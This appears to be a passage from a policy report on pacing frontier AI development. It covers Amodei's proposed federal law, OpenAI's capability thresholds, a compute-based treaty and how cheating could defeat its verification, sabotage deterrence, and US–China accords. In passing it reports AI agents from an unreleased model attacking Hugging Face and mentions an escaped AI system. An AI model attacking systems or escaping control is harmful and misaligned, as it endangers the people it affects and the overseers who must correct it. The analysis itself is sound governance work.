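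By 30 November he also wanted rules for what happens before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law, which Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and UA.News, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), describe in more detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
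- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with the same access as its employees.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until its safeguards had improved to match.

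The rules on training and internal use are the most important change since June, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Such a law would depend on tests that can find the danger and on officials willing to act on the results. Mowshowitz supports the audits but doubts that they would constrain companies. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law while keeping a separate policy, and he thinks a company that wanted to game a compulsory risk report could do so.

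Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, make the more fundamental objection that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes their warning that companies might therefore "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Tests catch some faults, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the objection gets stronger as systems approach superintelligence, when a wrong approval would matter most.

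Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban instead of case-by-case approval. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Regulators would still have to decide how close to that limit a company's AI may come. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

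### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Good's reasoning allows the intervals between generations of AI to keep shrinking. If every generation needed its predecessor's help, a compulsory 60-day wait would stop them from shrinking indefinitely, because ten generations would take at least 600 days however fast the machines worked. The rule would therefore slow development most during an intelligence explosion, when the intervals would otherwise be shortest.

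But researchers can keep working with the previous AI model while they wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, or only about two waiting periods, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

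The exact figures depend on a forecast that nobody can test in advance. They rest on a more robust point, that little is lost by waiting whenever the old model is nearly as good as the new one. A company could keep that gap small by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the rule. To prevent this, the law would have to measure improvement from the last model that had completed a wait.

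Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast". A longer wait would help more, and Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own 14-day wait.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In an essay published a few hours after Amodei's, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

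OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using a combination of perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is lower for better models. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

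Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its systems much more capable. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its own private code.

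The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. According to Diario TI, the main difference from Amodei's plan is who decides, because OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and Amodei on the law. The two could work together, since Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure and a law could supply the inspectors and penalties that OpenAI's plan lacks.

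### Do such rules protect the companies that already lead?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that only the incumbents can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut out new competitors. Compliance does cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If it cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

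The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Amodei's threshold of computing power would exempt a start-up that trains small models or builds products on another company's model, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. If the waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial rule does, it would mainly burden the leader, and a company in second place could use that time to catch up.

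Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's June essay partly answers this, since he wanted to limit the power to block models to the four named risks and to protect companies from political favouritism. That protection requires public rules, because companies cannot tell whether a secret rule treats them and their rivals alike. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had not published its framework, which left unclear even which models it covered.

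The companies' lobbying may be better evidence of their motives than their essays. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agreed with much of what Amodei wrote. But he said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* puts the threshold in Anthropic's draft at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Amodei now says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock proposed testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. The Congress that convenes in January could do this, and Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

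### Checking a treaty through chips

A national law does not bind foreign rivals, so many supporters of pacing also want an international agreement. In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked for a way to slow development, which supporters said was different from an immediate halt. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not disabling the brakes and not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another commentator admitted having no idea how to measure a speed limit for AI development.

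The most promising approach is to measure computing power. In November 2025 the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a detailed draft treaty based on this approach. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip many AI companies were using in 2023.

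An H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit, so inspectors could ignore groups of that size. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach it in about seven hours. Inspectors must therefore know both where the large data centres are and what they are being used for.

Verification would have three stages:

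1. **Count the chips.** Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record them as they leave and follow each sale.
2. **Find the data centres.** Large ones need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Inspectors would visit and check the chips against the register.
3. **Check the work.** Chips would regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a method of this kind in 2023.

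Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 1% of the registered chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one chip from that run. The same sample size would be enough whether the country had 100,000 chips or ten million.

However, random checks cannot find chips that were never registered. Companies bought millions before any register existed, smugglers have moved some across borders, and China makes its own. A government could also keep a secret data centre, much as Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one.

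A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 27 times as many, which is more than GPT-4 needed. MIRI's draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. That ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit itself, because a few people can do such research with little equipment.

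Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect from outside, because the model spends much of its training producing answers for a program to score, which looks much like answering customers. Inspectors would need to see the software and some of the results, which companies regard as trade secrets and governments may regard as military secrets. War on the Rocks (2026) identifies hard-to-detect cheating and reluctance to reveal capabilities as obstacles to AI arms control.

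In June, Anthropic suggested the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for an agreement on AI, according to Scientific American. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned these missiles altogether, so finding even one after the deadline would have proved a breach. An AI chip would not be proof by itself, since most of its uses would still be legal. An AI treaty would therefore require closer and more constant inspection, and MIRI's team conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for it.

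### Putting pressure on China

If China will not agree to slow down, the United States could try to pressure it to agree. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious targets are advanced chips and the machines that make them.

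Whether the threat of throttling would persuade China to accept a deal depends on both the deal's terms and how much throttling would hurt. Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 10 and an equal deal at 8. It would refuse the deal unless throttling would reduce the value of racing to, say, 7. If the deal instead fixed China in second place and was worth only 5 to it, the same threat would fail.

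The threat also works only if China expects to avoid the penalty by agreeing. Amodei wants to seek cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the United States keeps its present controls whatever China does, it cannot offer to lift them in return for a slowdown and can only threaten to tighten them.

The main objection is that China can retaliate and adapt. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Throttling also gives China more reason to develop its own chip industry. If China succeeded, the United States would lose its leverage, and inspectors would find it harder to count the world's chips.

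### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on a more dangerous threat, sabotage. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They argue that a state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded, and that knowing this would give each side reason not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

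Sabotage could start with spies or insiders who secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could attack data centres or their power supplies with malware, and as a last resort with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are hard to defend. To keep the threat stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, and build data centres away from cities.

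For this to work, each state must be able to recognise a bid for dominance in time. Suppose a rival makes such a bid in 5% of years, and intelligence services detect 80% of these bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 1,000 years they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A state that acted on every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time, and the state it wrongly acted against might respond with force.

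Hidden or scattered data centres would make such errors more likely, as would a breakthrough in software, which satellites cannot detect. In 1962 and 1983, soldiers had to decide whether ambiguous signs meant a nuclear attack. Officials watching for a superintelligence would have to interpret signs that nobody has seen before.

Sabotage may also do little more than delay development. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A developer with a copy of its model elsewhere could recover even faster. The saboteur would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk war.

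Two states that could watch each other closely enough to avoid these mistakes would also have much of the information needed to verify a treaty. Deterrence could then discourage cheating, but it is a poor substitute for verification when neither side can see what the other is doing.

### Winning first and then slowing down

Another strategy is for a careful country or project to get far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. It could then use the extra time to work on safety, or use its advanced systems to help with safety research. Amodei's plan includes a version of this strategy. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes his view that the United States can "get the best of both worlds" by combining regulation at home with strict controls on exports to China.

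He supports the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to stop China from using data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

A lead gives the leader only limited extra time for safety work. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and drops to half speed while its rival keeps its pace. The rival catches up after 18 months. In that time the leader has made nine months of progress, so it has gained nine months. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would catch up after nine months, and the gain would be the same.

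On these assumptions, the American lead over China would provide no more than one year of the "extra year or two" Amodei wants, since he puts the lead at six to 12 months at most. Export controls could provide more time by slowing Chinese developers down, but stolen weights or published research would reduce the time gained. The American companies would also have to slow down together.

The main objection to trying to win is that it can intensify the race. China cannot tell whether the United States wants a lead to be careful or to dominate, and a later American government could change its mind. War on the Rocks quotes Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese five-year plan that calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Each side can read such statements as proof that coming second would be dangerous. In the 2013 race model, this corresponds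 to greater enmity, which makes both sides take more risks.

The leader must also recognise when to stop racing. It can always argue that its lead is still too small. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued even after its original rival had dropped out. According to InfoCom, Trump has used the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, while Amodei thinks the American lead leaves room for stricter ones. The strategy would be more believable if the leader announced in advance when it would slow down and let outsiders check that it had.

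### What governments and companies have agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains no such promise. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

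Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. A later law could build on the auditors' work, but a company could meet all these terms while developing AI as fast as it liked.

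The September agreement between the United States and China is equally modest. Before Xi's visit to the White House, Treasury secretary Bessent proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. War on the Rocks reports that, according to the American account, Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. According to the Chinese account, which was vaguer, the two countries could continue their dialogue and AI must stay under human control.

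These are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to share information and prevent misunderstandings. Arms control limits what a state may have or do, and usually provides ways to check compliance. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, but both would remain free to build more capable systems.

Such measures have still been useful between rivals. During the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, the United States used its hotline to Moscow to prevent miscalculations, and in 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to reduce the danger of incidents at sea. But a government can easily abandon a voluntary measure. In 2023, during its war with Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, the Vienna Document.

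An AI channel would also depend on companies to detect incidents and report them to their governments quickly. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own agents were involved. If a similar attack hit a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might have to decide how to respond before anyone in Washington knew where it had come from.

Both governments have talked, but neither has slowed down. Bessent did not offer a slowdown in his November speech, and China has rejected one too. The Shenzhen declaration that month did not even limit nuclear weapons, which are much easier to count than training runs.
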